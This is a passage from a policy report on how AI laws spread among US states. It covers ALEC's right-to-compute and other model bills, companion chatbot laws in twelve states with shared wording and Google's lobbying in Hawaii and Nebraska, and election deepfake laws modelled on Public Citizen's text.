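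The state legislature has more freedom than the county. It can pass a later law that overrides the test, or make a particular use of AI unlawful so that the right no longer covers it. A constitutional amendment, which New Hampshire also considered, would be harder to get around.

| State | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 | Signed April 2025 |
| Idaho | S 1067 (2025) | Apparently failed in committee |
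| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | Introduced 1 December 2025; passed the House 11 March 2026; did not become law |
| Ohio | Similar bill | Pending in March 2026 |
| South Dakota | Similar bill | Pending in March 2026 |
| South Carolina | Similar bill | Pending in March 2026 |

R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* lists the three pending bills. Americans for Prosperity identifies the Idaho bill, while Gizmodo reports only that a similar measure failed there. New Hampshire's bill seemed likely to succeed when a House committee approved it 15–0, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute*. According to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*, the Senate voted on the bill on 14 May, and its final status is "interim study", which means that legislators set it aside for further review.

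### The seven models in the 2026 toolkit

ALEC released its toolkit on 2 March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit contains six model bills and a resolution.

| Model | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Right to Compute Act | Makes governments justify restrictions on lawful computing |
| Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act | Bans taxes that single out AI |
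| Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act | Confirms that existing discrimination law applies when someone uses AI |
| Stop Deepfake CSAM Act | Extends laws on child sexual abuse material to AI-made images |
| Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act | Extends "revenge pornography" laws to deepfakes |
| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | Creates the policy office, inventories and laboratory |
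| Resolution in Support of Free Market Solutions | Supports using existing law and opposes outright bans on AI |

According to ALEC's summary, the anti-discrimination model not only confirms existing law but also aims to avoid holding developers liable for other people's discrimination if the developers neither intended nor knowingly facilitated it. If hiring software ranked older applicants too low, a rejected applicant could still sue the employer. The vendor could argue that it had not known about the problem, but a state law could not protect it from claims under federal law.

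### How many bills come from ALEC's text?

Only one AI bill, New Hampshire's HB 1124, has a clear public link to an ALEC model, and it failed. *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, published by ALEC's advocacy arm, ALEC Action, describes the bill as building on the model's framework. But ALEC's text is so close to Montana's that the model's influence on the bill is hard to separate from Montana's.

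The ACLU and Brown researchers matched four bills to the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act. Utah's was probably SB 149, which came before the model. The other three could have drawn on either SB 149 or the model. The search ended before ALEC adopted its model bills on computing, taxes and discrimination.

Other reported links concern ideas more than wording. Morabito writes that a bill from Colorado's special session in August 2025 "mirrors" the anti-discrimination model, which ALEC had just adopted. AZ AI Agenda's *Smart ALECs take on AI* reports that Arizona legislators are "echoing" the proposals on computing and taxes. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* says Ohio's pending bill follows Montana's general approach to AI in critical infrastructure. ALEC had removed Montana's infrastructure duty from its model, so Ohio's sponsors may well have worked from Montana's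 law.

Only one bill, and no enacted AI law, can be traced to ALEC's text from this evidence, although some of the similar bills may have become law.

### The arguments over copying

R Street calls the spread of AI rules "policy contagion". It argues that states copy rules before anyone knows how they work, and regret it when problems appear. Its main example is Colorado, but it also cites California's requirement that large online platforms label AI-generated content. Governor Newsom asked legislators to fix the law before it took effect, but by then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. R Street also objects to Florida's proposed "AI Bill of Rights", which inspired a similar proposal in Louisiana. It argues that this spread leaves companies facing many different definitions and compliance rules.

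Colorado's repeal supports R Street's warning about untested laws. R Street also claimed that bills on algorithmic discrimination "continue to spread", but broad bills of that kind nearly disappeared in 2026. R Street recommends ALEC's models to legislators, so it doesn't object to all copying. ALEC adopted the Right to Compute Act about four months after Montana's governor signed the original, which left little time to learn how the law worked in practice.

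ALEC argues that broad rules burden small companies most, because large ones can more easily afford assessments and lawyers. Morabito argues that states should punish harmful conduct, such as fraud or discrimination, whatever technology someone uses. This approach avoids having to define AI, but it does little for job applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

Some critics object to private authorship. SourceWatch's *ALEC Boards and Task Forces*, from the watchdog group Center for Media and Democracy, complains that corporations fund almost all of ALEC's work and that their lobbyists vote on model bills alongside legislators. ALEC replies that elected officials introduce every draft and give final approval, and that a state legislature must still pass any bill. The tax act is consistent with both accounts, since a private group wrote it but legislators had to approve it. ALEC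 publishes its adopted models, which makes copying easier to check than it was with Workday's confidential draft, but a sponsor can still introduce the text without telling colleagues where it came from.

Others worry that right-to-compute laws mainly protect large companies. According to Gizmodo, critics warn that these laws could stop states and cities from regulating AI projects just as companies are building huge data centres. Morabito answers that the model is not "a blank check", because preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres all count as compelling interests. Higher electricity bills are not on that list, but the list is not exhaustive, so a government could still try to persuade a court that they qualify.

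ALEC addressed electricity costs separately in July 2026 with a set of principles for data centres. In them, ALEC opposes bans and moratoria but says companies should pay the costs their data centres add to the power system. A state would still have to turn that principle into binding rules, and if the state had a right-to-compute law, a data-centre company could challenge those rules as a restriction on computing.

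## Companion chatbot laws and the competing drafts behind them

Laws on companion chatbots have spread much faster than Workday's draft or ALEC's models did. These chatbots can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over time. In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions, according to testimony collected with that of the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026). Several families have sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides.

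By July 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, ten of them passed that year. Legislators had many texts to choose from. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covers 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, with sponsors from both parties. Federal plans to preempt state AI laws make an exception for child safety, so these sponsors had less to fear from the federal government than Colorado's did.

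### The first laws, in New York and California

New York passed its law as part of the 2025 state budget. It covers an "AI companion", a system that remembers earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asks emotional questions the user didn't prompt, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Companies must tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. Companies must also have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The law has no special rules for minors, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

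California's SB 243 has a broader definition, covering systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore qualify even if nobody markets it as a companion. A company must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and it must have a protocol on suicide and self-harm. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also give a reminder every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Unlike New York's law, it lets people sue if a violation injures them.

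Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill within hours of signing SB 243, according to Associated Press' *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. That bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Newsom thought it might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots, since no company can guarantee everything a chatbot will produce. Sponsors in other states could therefore choose between the signed text, which relies on reminders and protocols, and the vetoed one, which would have allowed minors access only to chatbots that companies could ensure were safe.

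### Twelve states with companion chatbot laws

Published counts of these laws differ. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states enacted one in the first half of 2026, but it names only eleven, and two of those, California and New York, passed their laws in 2025. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists the same eleven, plus a Hawaii bill then awaiting the governor's signature.

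The signed copy of the Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that both chambers passed the bill, SB 3001, on 6 May 2026. Governor Josh Green signed it on 14 July as Act 248, which brings the count to twelve states.

| State | Law | Enacted | Reminders that the chatbot is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | S 3008C | 2025 | Every three hours |
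| California | SB 243 | 2025 | Every three hours for minors |
| Washington | HB 2225 | March 2026 | Every three hours; hourly for minors |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | March 2026 | Every three hours for minors |
| Idaho | SB 1297 | 2026 | Every three hours for minors |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | April 2026 | Every three hours for minors |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | May 2026 | Every three hours; hourly for minors |
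| Colorado | HB 1263 | 2026 | Every three hours |
| Georgia | SB 540 | 2026 | Every three hours; trackers disagree on minors |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | 2026 | Every three hours |
| Rhode Island | SB 2195 | 2026 | Every three hours |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 | July 2026 | Hourly for minors |

Gluck and Fryc list 16 enacted laws in 15 states, because they also include laws on mental-health chatbots and on chatbots in general. Their list adds Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, and a second New York budget law. The trackers also differ on details. For Georgia, MultiState reports reminders every three hours for all users, while Gluck and Fryc report hourly reminders for minors.

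### What later states kept and changed

Oregon and Washington built on California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Washington's definition of a companion chatbot resembles California's, and both start from a system with a "natural language interface", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

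Washington went further than California in restricting how chatbots may behave. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, which include building a romantic bond or asking for gifts to keep the relationship going. A chatbot that tells a 14-year-old it will be lonely unless she buys it a virtual present could break the rule without producing anything sexual. BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) describes the law as stronger than those of California, New York and Oregon. Like California and Oregon, Washington lets people sue.

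The suicide protocol has spread to all of the laws, and some states have added to it. MultiState reports that Georgia and Washington include eating disorders, while Connecticut and Rhode Island cover threats to other people. Connecticut's rules are part of SB 5, which also covers automated employment decisions.

Idaho's law "closely follows Nebraska's model", according to Orrick. The two bills moved through their legislatures at the same time, and Idaho's passed in early April, shortly before Nebraska's. Idaho's legislators must therefore have worked from Nebraska's pending bill or from a text that both states shared.

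### Six bills with similar exemptions

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills from Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with Oregon's law. It found all six "structurally similar" to Oregon's but with changes that favoured companies. Five later became law, and Arizona's governor vetoed the other.

All the bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) excludes any "feature within another software application" that is not itself a conversational AI service. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI transparency, told Hawaii legislators that such wording would exempt Google's Gemini and Meta AI. That is only partly right for Gemini, because its separate app is itself a conversational service. But a chatbot that a teenager opens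 inside a social network could well be exempt, even if it behaves exactly like one in a separate app.

The bills also limited who could sue, and the strictest allowed only the attorney general to do so. Jaisimha told Transformer that this is a problem in states where the attorney general lacks staff. He also told Hawaii legislators that the technology industry had been neutral on private suits in California, Oregon and Washington, and asked why Hawaii's residents should have less protection.

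Each bill also set a standard for when a company must treat someone as a minor. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Arizona's rules for minors applied only to account holders. Advocates objected that a company could ignore strong signs that a user was a child, particularly when the child had no account.

The bills share wording as well as structure. Nebraska's bill, dated 21 January 2026, and Hawaii's, dated 23 January, define a conversational AI service in almost the same words and list the same six exemptions in the same order. Both also forbid giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals". Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2311* (2026) has the same definition of an account holder as Nebraska's bill, except that it shortens "artificial intelligence" to "AI". Three sets of drafters would not have arrived at this wording independently.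 They also can't have copied it from Oregon's enacted law, which passed in March.

The Hawaii State Legislature's first draft, from January, appears to combine several sources. It covered systems "integrated into" another platform but exempted features within other software a few lines later. Someone had probably added the broader wording to an existing definition without removing the exemption. The draft also repeated parts of California's SB 243, including a duty to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Another clause required companies to notify users of their "duty of care", although nothing else in the bill created one. That clause may have been left over from a stricter draft.

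### Google's role

Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, according to Transformer. In Nebraska its representative, Tim Hruza, told a committee that the company had spoken with the sponsor since he introduced the bill. In Hawaii the company twice submitted written amendments, and it suggested more changes at a hearing in March.

Nobody has shown that Google wrote the text the bills share. Transformer infers that someone coordinated them, and the matching wording supports that. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said industry lobbyists commonly supply whole bills and then recruit local groups to back them, and that Silicon Valley was doing the same with these bills. She does not name Google or identify an author in the remarks Transformer quotes. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade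 group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google and the sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about who shaped the bills.

In its Hawaii testimony, Google praised the bill for giving tools to parents of children under 13, but Hawaii's draft set that age at 16. Nebraska's draft set it at 13. Google had evidently written its testimony with a text like Nebraska's in mind, though it may have reused what it had prepared for Nebraska, where the hearing was a day earlier.

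The other clue is an edit to the clause that protects AI developers when another company uses their model. In March, Google asked Hawaii to add the word "conversational" and the phrase "made available to the public", in testimony filed with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). A Nebraska amendment had added "conversational" in the same place two weeks earlier, and Arizona's bill came to refer to a service "made available to the public by a third-party operator". Either a revised version of the shared text was circulating or Google was asking each state for the same changes, but neither possibility shows who wrote the original.

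### How Hawaii's bill changed

Hawaii has the fullest public record of what Google asked for and what it got. Google's first requests are in testimony filed with the *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). The Senate committees' changes are in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026).

| Google's request, February 2026 | Senate committees | Act 248 |
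|---|---|---|
| Reminders every three hours, not every hour | Agreed | Hourly for minors |
| No separate duty to prevent suicide-related content | Agreed | No such duty, but companies must report their protocols |
| No notices about unsuitability for minors or a duty of care | Agreed | No such notices |
| Cover only people with an account | Agreed | Only people with an account |
| Remove the wording on integrated chatbots | Agreed | New definition, with neither that wording nor the exemption |
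| Remove the clause that makes violations an unfair practice | Refused | Clause kept, but no private suits |
| A year to prepare | Start delayed to July 2027 | In force on signature |

The committees gave some of the same reasons as Google. Both called the duty on suicide-related content "duplicative". Google wanted three-hour reminders to match California and New York, and the committees cited "parity with other states" in their report. They don't credit Google with any particular change, but its testimony very likely had some effect.

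The House and the final negotiators then undid part of what Google had won. They restored hourly reminders, dropped the delay, and replaced the broad definition of a conversational service with New York's three-part definition of an AI companion, copied nearly word for word. The new definition removed the exemption for chatbots inside other services but narrowed the law to chatbots that simulate a relationship.

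Hawaii's attorney general, not Google, objected to one of the advocates' most important protections. The January draft would have restricted chatbot statements to minors that "simulate emotional dependence" or romance. The office's lawyers warned that a court might strike down these rules because they regulated speech by its content and used vague terms. The lawyers recommended deleting the rules, and the committees did. Google had praised the restrictions on romantic and human-like personas in its earlier testimony, and it repeated that praise in March, after the committees had removed them.

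Aidgentic, a local company that builds tools on other firms' AI models, opposed the bill for a different reason. The bill held operators responsible while protecting the developers of the underlying models, and Aidgentic argued that a small firm can't fix a flaw in a model it doesn't control. Act 248 kept the protection for developers when a third party builds the companion.

### From LB 1185 to LB 525 in Nebraska

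Senator Eliot Bostar presented Nebraska's LB 1185 to the banking committee on 9 February 2026. According to the transcript in Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee* (2026), Senator Brad von Gillern had just received a letter from TechNet, a technology trade group, and asked whether the group had brought Bostar the bill. Bostar replied that his own interest in the subject had prompted the bill and that he had then worked with industry on the right "statutory solutions", but he didn't say who had written the text.

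Nobody testified against the bill. Google, the trade association Tech Nebraska and the Greater Omaha Chamber all supported it, and the two business groups praised it for leaving enforcement to the attorney general. Mary Pipher, a clinical psychologist who had not planned to speak, also supported it and warned that children who use a chatbot as a therapist may think they are getting help when they aren't.

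The committee approved the bill 8–0 with amendments, listed in the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026). One made enforcement by the attorney general optional by changing "shall" to "may". Another exempted chatbots that a business uses only for customer service. Its wording closely follows an exemption in New York's 2025 law, including the phrase "customer service account information". CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked Hawaii for an almost identical exemption in March, and Arizona's Senate adapted the wording for government agencies. The New York clause had thus reached three other legislatures, though Hawaii's final law doesn't include it.

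Legislators moved provisions from LB 1185, which never passed on its own, into LB 525, a farm data privacy bill that Senator Mike Jacobson had introduced for the governor. The combined bill passed on 10 April (Nebraska Legislature, *Ag privacy, AI protections for minors approved*), and the governor approved it on 14 April (Nebraska Legislature, *Legislative Bill 525*, 2026).

The change of bill number can mislead anyone who tracks individual bills. FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) lists LB 1185 as "indefinitely postponed", which normally means a bill has died. In March, Transformer had described it as the only one of the six likely to fail. A study that compares whole bills could also miss the copying, because half of the enacted text deals with tractor and farm data, which would lower the similarity score.

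### Arizona's veto

Arizona's HB 2311 began with much the same text as Nebraska's bill, but the Senate added many limits on age checks. These barred companies from making access depend on a digital identification system, unless federal law required one, and required them to delete age data after use. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311* records a final Senate vote of 28–0. House support fell from 43–13 on the original version to 35–20 on the final one.

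Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed the bill on 19 June 2026. According to the fact sheet, she objected that it prohibited families from suing, limited the damages they could receive and restricted the state's ability to bring cases. The bill capped total penalties at $500,000 per operator, the same cap as in LB 1185. It also barred the attorney general from extending the law's requirements through rules, enforcement actions or settlements, which may be the restriction on the state she meant.

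Hobbs therefore rejected some of the terms that Nebraska's business groups had welcomed. As with the Colorado-style bills, a governor rejected a text that legislators had readily supported, but Hobbs thought this bill was too weak on companies.

### A 15-year-old without an account

The differences between these laws matter most for users who haven't registered. Suppose a 15-year-old opens a general-purpose chatbot in a web browser without creating an account. She tells it her age, talks to it for four hours and then mentions hurting herself.

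| Question | California SB 243 | Nebraska, using LB 1185's text | Hawaii Act 248 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the chatbot? | Probably | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Do the rules for minors protect her? | Yes, if the company "knows" her age | No | No |
| Must the company's crisis protocol cover her? | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Could her family sue under the law? | Yes, if a violation injured her | No | No |

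In California, the main dispute would be over whether the company knew her age. Her family could say that she told the chatbot. The company could answer that no employee read the message and that people often lie about their age online. If a court sided with the family, the company should have sent her a reminder after three hours. The crisis protocol covers users of any age, so it would apply either way.

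Nebraska's law takes effect in July 2027. LB 1185 gave its protections for minors only to a "minor account holder", so a child using a chatbot without an account would not get them, even if she typed her age. The company would still need a protocol for responding to self-harm, because that duty refers to "user prompts" and the bill doesn't limit "user" to people with accounts. If she opened the chatbot inside another app, the exemption for features of other software could remove this duty too.

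Hawaii's law might not apply at all. To count as an AI companion, a chatbot must remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue, and many general chatbots don't do all three. Even if this one does, Act 248's crisis protocol covers prompts from a "user", defined as someone with an account, so read literally it excludes her. She would still be entitled to a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

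This gap dates from February, when Hawaii's Senate deleted the original draft's coverage of anyone who used a service "as a guest". Google had asked for the deletion, saying that companies can meet the bill's requirements only when people are logged in. That argument is reasonable for parental controls, which need an account, but much weaker for crisis referrals, since a chatbot can display a hotline number to anyone. Google said that it refers users to crisis services "regardless of age".

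### Age checks and privacy

Companies and advocates both criticise the "reasonable certainty" standard, for opposite reasons. The Young People's Alliance, a youth-led advocacy group, told Hawaii legislators that a company which never asks users' ages could claim it was never certain. It wanted the law to apply when a company "should reasonably know" that a user is a minor. Under that wording, a company could not ignore signs of age, such as a user talking about ninth-grade homework every evening.

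The Chamber of Progress argued that even the weaker standard could push companies to verify ages or collect more behavioural data. Bagchi told Transformer that nobody can verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive". The objection is reasonable, because an adult who wants to ask a chatbot about an illness may not want to upload a passport first. A company that guesses ages from conversations has to analyse intimate material and will sometimes guess wrong.

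But the objection is weaker against rules that could apply to users of any age, such as a crisis protocol or a reminder that the chatbot is AI. MultiState reports that some states apply their restrictions to all users for this reason. Romantic and sexual conversations are harder to regulate, because adults may lawfully choose them but legislators want to keep them from children. For those, a state has to accept age checks, the risk that some children won't be identified, or limits on adults.

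Hawaii's Act mostly favors privacy. Its findings say that regulation should not force companies to collect identity documents, and the Act leaves the knowledge standard at "reasonable certainty". New York has since required age checks but limited how companies carry them out.

### The advocates' drafts

Advocates also wrote their own model bills. The People-First Chatbot Bill appeared in January 2026, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, followed with the Safe AI for Kids Act in July. Advocates and companies disagree mainly over a duty of care, testing, limits on data and private suits. The institute's draft came after all twelve states in the table had passed their bills, so it can't have been a source for any of them.

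In Hawaii, the advocacy group Young People's Alliance opposed SB 3001 as it stood in March and recommended replacing its weaker provisions with several parts of a rival bill, HB 1782. HB 1782 aimed to protect minors from "manipulative, deceptive, or unsafe design practices", according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *HB1782 SD2* (2026). The group warned that without these changes, lobbyists would present SB 3001 as a national model, as it said they were already doing with California's SB 243.

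The House briefly took up the group's main suggestion. By 1 April its version of SB 3001 barred "manipulative techniques intended to foster emotional dependency", as quoted in the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). HB 1782 had used the same words. Act 248 omits them and instead forbids a companion chatbot to produce outputs that discourage a minor from ending the conversation. That rule could prohibit a chatbot from begging a child to stay, but it would not stop the chatbot from calling itself the child's boyfriend.

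Hawaii's first draft mentioned a duty of care without creating one, and the committees removed the reference. Act 248 lists particular measures, such as reminders and parental tools, instead of imposing a general duty like the one in Colorado's first AI law. Companies can build listed measures into a product more easily, but the list gives less help to a child harmed by a design it doesn't cover.

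**Data limits.** The consumer-affairs department asked for a provision like HB 1782's, requiring companies to collect only the data they need. The Senate first added such limits for minors. The Hawaii State Legislature's second Senate draft applied them to every account holder and also banned targeted advertising and profiling to increase engagement. TechNet objected that the bill had moved from safety into business models and privacy. NetChoice, another trade group, said the advertising ban would remove the income that supports free services. Google asked for a definition that would still allow advertising based on what users did on a company's own sites. Act 248 contains none of these limits.

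According to the Young People's Alliance, HB 1782 would have let families sue, which the group argued would also reduce the attorney general's workload. The bill did not pass. Act 248 bars private suits under it. It treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, so the state can use its general consumer-protection law, but the Act includes none of the money that state agencies had requested for enforcement.

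Advocates' demands for outside checks made more progress in California, which returned to the subject a year after SB 243. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Companies must publish the assessments every year, according to *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (Xinhua, 2026). Newsom also approved limits on chatbot sessions in the same group of child-safety bills, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). WilmerHale reports that one of California's 2026 bills on chatbots and children created a right to sue.

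Critics of Workday's draft had wanted the same audit requirement for hiring software and did not get it. Legislators may find it easier to require outside checks for products that children use. Auditors will still need agreed ways to test how a chatbot affects a child over weeks or months, which is harder than checking whether it produces a banned image.

New York returned to the subject in October with a new law, S 9051, which prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, including pretending to be human and encouraging emotional dependency. Hawaii's attorney general had thought this kind of behaviour too vague to regulate safely, and companies may raise the same free-speech objections against New York's law. Levy reports that New York's attorney general can ask a court to shut down a chatbot or order a company to destroy data. Penalties can reach $25,000, according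 to Xinhua.

The law requires companies to offer several ways to check a user's age, including at least one that doesn't depend on a government identity document. They must delete the age data after the check, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. From 1 January 2027, a company that offers a companion chatbot in New York will therefore have to find out whether a user is a minor. In Hawaii and Nebraska, the test is only what the company already knows about people with accounts. Most legislatures begin their next sessions that month, and sponsors can then copy either approach from an enacted law.

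## Deepfake laws on elections and sexual images

More states have passed laws on deepfakes than on hiring software or companion chatbots. As of January 2026, 46 states had laws on sexual deepfakes and 28 had laws on deepfakes in political communications, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. The political laws have fared worse in court. Federal judges have blocked laws in California and Hawaii, and many of the political laws still in force share features with the blocked ones.

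### How election laws spread

Texas passed the first state law on election deepfakes in June 2019. The law made it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, if the intent was to injure a candidate or influence the result. California followed in October with AB 730, which let candidates sue over unlabeled deceptive media distributed in the 60 days before an election. No other state passed an election deepfake law until 2023.

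| Year | States passing their first law | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | California, Texas | 2 |
| 2020–2022 | None | 0 |
| 2023 | Michigan, Minnesota, Washington | 3 |
| 2024 | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana, Massachusetts, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin | 16 |
| 2025 | Kentucky, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, South Dakota | 7 |
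| 2026, to mid-June | Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee, Vermont | 5 |

These dates come from *Tracker*, a list of state bills kept by the consumer-advocacy nonprofit Public Citizen. They cover 33 states, but the Massachusetts law expired in February 2025 and a court struck down Hawaii's, which leaves 31. Public Citizen seems to exclude those two as well, since it called Maryland the 30th state in May 2026, and Louisiana followed in June.

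MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also gives a total of 31, but includes Hawaii. So does the National Conference of State Legislatures, whose figures Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* cites as 29 laws in effect, plus California's and Hawaii's. Each list must therefore leave out at least one state that Public Citizen includes.

The surge in 2024 followed widely reported robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's primary that January and told Democrats to save their vote for November. Senator Ruth Hardy of Vermont cited the calls as a reason for her bill, S.23, although she knew of no similar case in Vermont, according to VTDigger's *Senate bill would regulate use of deepfakes in leadup to Vermont elections* (2025).

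Legislators also looked at each other's laws directly. In March 2024, members of a Montana committee asked their staff for examples from elsewhere. The Montana Legislature's *Regulating AI Elections Examples Memo Attachments* (2024) lists recent laws from ten states, five of which had acted since January. Montana passed its own law a year later.

A few governors vetoed these bills. Louisiana's governor vetoed two in 2024, and the state enacted one two years later. Virginia Governor Youngkin vetoed two in March 2025, when he also vetoed the state's version of the Colorado AI Act.

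### Public Citizen's model text

Public Citizen also writes and lobbies for legislation. Its *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* forbids distributing a deceptive deepfake of a candidate or party within 90 days of an election unless it carries a label. In *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers*, the organisation offers to tailor its models to each state.

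Public Citizen appears to have built its election model from laws that states had already passed. The model defines a "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake", but several of its exemptions refer to "materially deceptive audio or visual media", a term it never defines. California's 2019 law used that term. The model also sets a higher fine for people with "prior convictions", although its fines are civil and so don't result in convictions. That wording probably came from a criminal statute. Minnesota's 2023 law may be the source, since it has the same three levels of penalty: for repeat offenders, for people who intend to cause violence, and for everyone else.

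Ilana Beller, a Public Citizen lobbyist, advocated for Vermont's law, S.23, and presented slides to a legislative committee in February 2025. The version that the Senate passed that spring, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2025), covered media made "with the intent to injure the reputation of a candidate" or "to otherwise deceive a voter", which is almost the same as the model's wording.

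The final law, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), keeps much of the model's structure, including the 90-day window, the phrase "deceptive and fraudulent", the rule that long audio recordings must repeat the label every two minutes, and fines of $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000. Legislators corrected "prior convictions" to "prior violations" and added a fourth fine of $15,000 for repeat offenders who intend violence.

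They also narrowed the bill. In January 2025 John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, warned that a court would probably reject it. *FIRE Testimony* (Coleman, 2025) quotes a draft that covered anyone who "knows or should have known" that media was deceptive. The final law requires actual knowledge. *Side by Side* (Sehgal, 2026), a comparison for legislators, includes a draft that would have covered any fake of a candidate meant to "unduly influence the outcome of an election". The enacted version covers only fakes meant to do so by giving voters materially false information.

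Public Citizen's figures can make the model bill look more influential than it was. *Vermont would take first logical step with new AI bill* (Addison Independent, 2025) reported that legislators had introduced a version of S.23 in 49 states and passed it in 21. *AI Election Deepfakes* (Beller, 2025) gives the same numbers, but for legislation "addressing this issue". Those totals include Texas's criminal law, which came almost seven years before Vermont's and has little in common with it.

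### Bans and disclosure rules

Election deepfake laws can ban people from distributing certain fakes, usually for a set period before an election, or require them to label the fakes. Many laws combine the two by banning fakes during a pre-election window but exempting labeled ones, so in practice they require labels during that window. As of July 2025, 18 of the 28 states with election deepfake laws had such a window, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025).

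| Clause | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | Public Citizen's model | Vermont S.23 | Oregon SB 1571 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Ban, with a label option for a few speakers | Ban unless labelled | Ban unless labelled | Ban unless labelled | Label required |
| Covered media | Realistic fakes of candidates, officials or voting equipment that are likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in a result | Realistic fakes that support or oppose a candidate or ballot question | Realistic fakes of a candidate or party | Realistic fakes that injure a candidate's reputation or give voters materially false information | Realistic fakes in campaign communications about candidates or ballot measures |
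| Time window | 120 days before an election, and in some cases 60 days after | Early February of an election year to the general election | 90 days before | 90 days before | None |
| State of mind | Knowing distribution with "malice" | Reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Intent to injure or deceive; distributor knew or should have known | Knowledge that the media is deceptive | None stated |
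| Satire | Allowed only with a label | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Who may sue | Government and anyone who receives the fake | State and county officials, the person shown, candidates likely to be injured, and groups representing voters | The candidate shown; an election agency can impose fines | The candidate shown, the attorney general and local prosecutors | The secretary of state, or the attorney general if the secretary is involved |

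The Oregon Legislature's *An Act Relating to the use of artificial intelligence in campaign communications* (2024) says that a campaign communication with synthetic media "must include a disclosure", but it contains no ban. A campaign that labels a deepfake therefore complies, even on the day before the election. MultiState nevertheless groups Oregon with Maryland, Minnesota and Texas as states that prohibit deceptive deepfakes even with a label. Axios, using figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures, names only the other three, which matches the statute.

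Oregon's law is broad in another way, because it applies all year and doesn't require intent to deceive. But it only lets courts order a violator to stop and impose a penalty of up to $10,000, so a candidate can't sue for damages under it.

Label requirements vary too. Vermont prescribes the label's wording and requires text that an average viewer can easily read. Colorado also requires the file's metadata, the hidden information attached to it, to identify the tool that made the deepfake and when it was made, according to MultiState.

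### The First Amendment test

The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including much false speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that lies are generally unprotected. States can punish some lies, such as defamation and fraud, but these usually involve a specific harm to someone.

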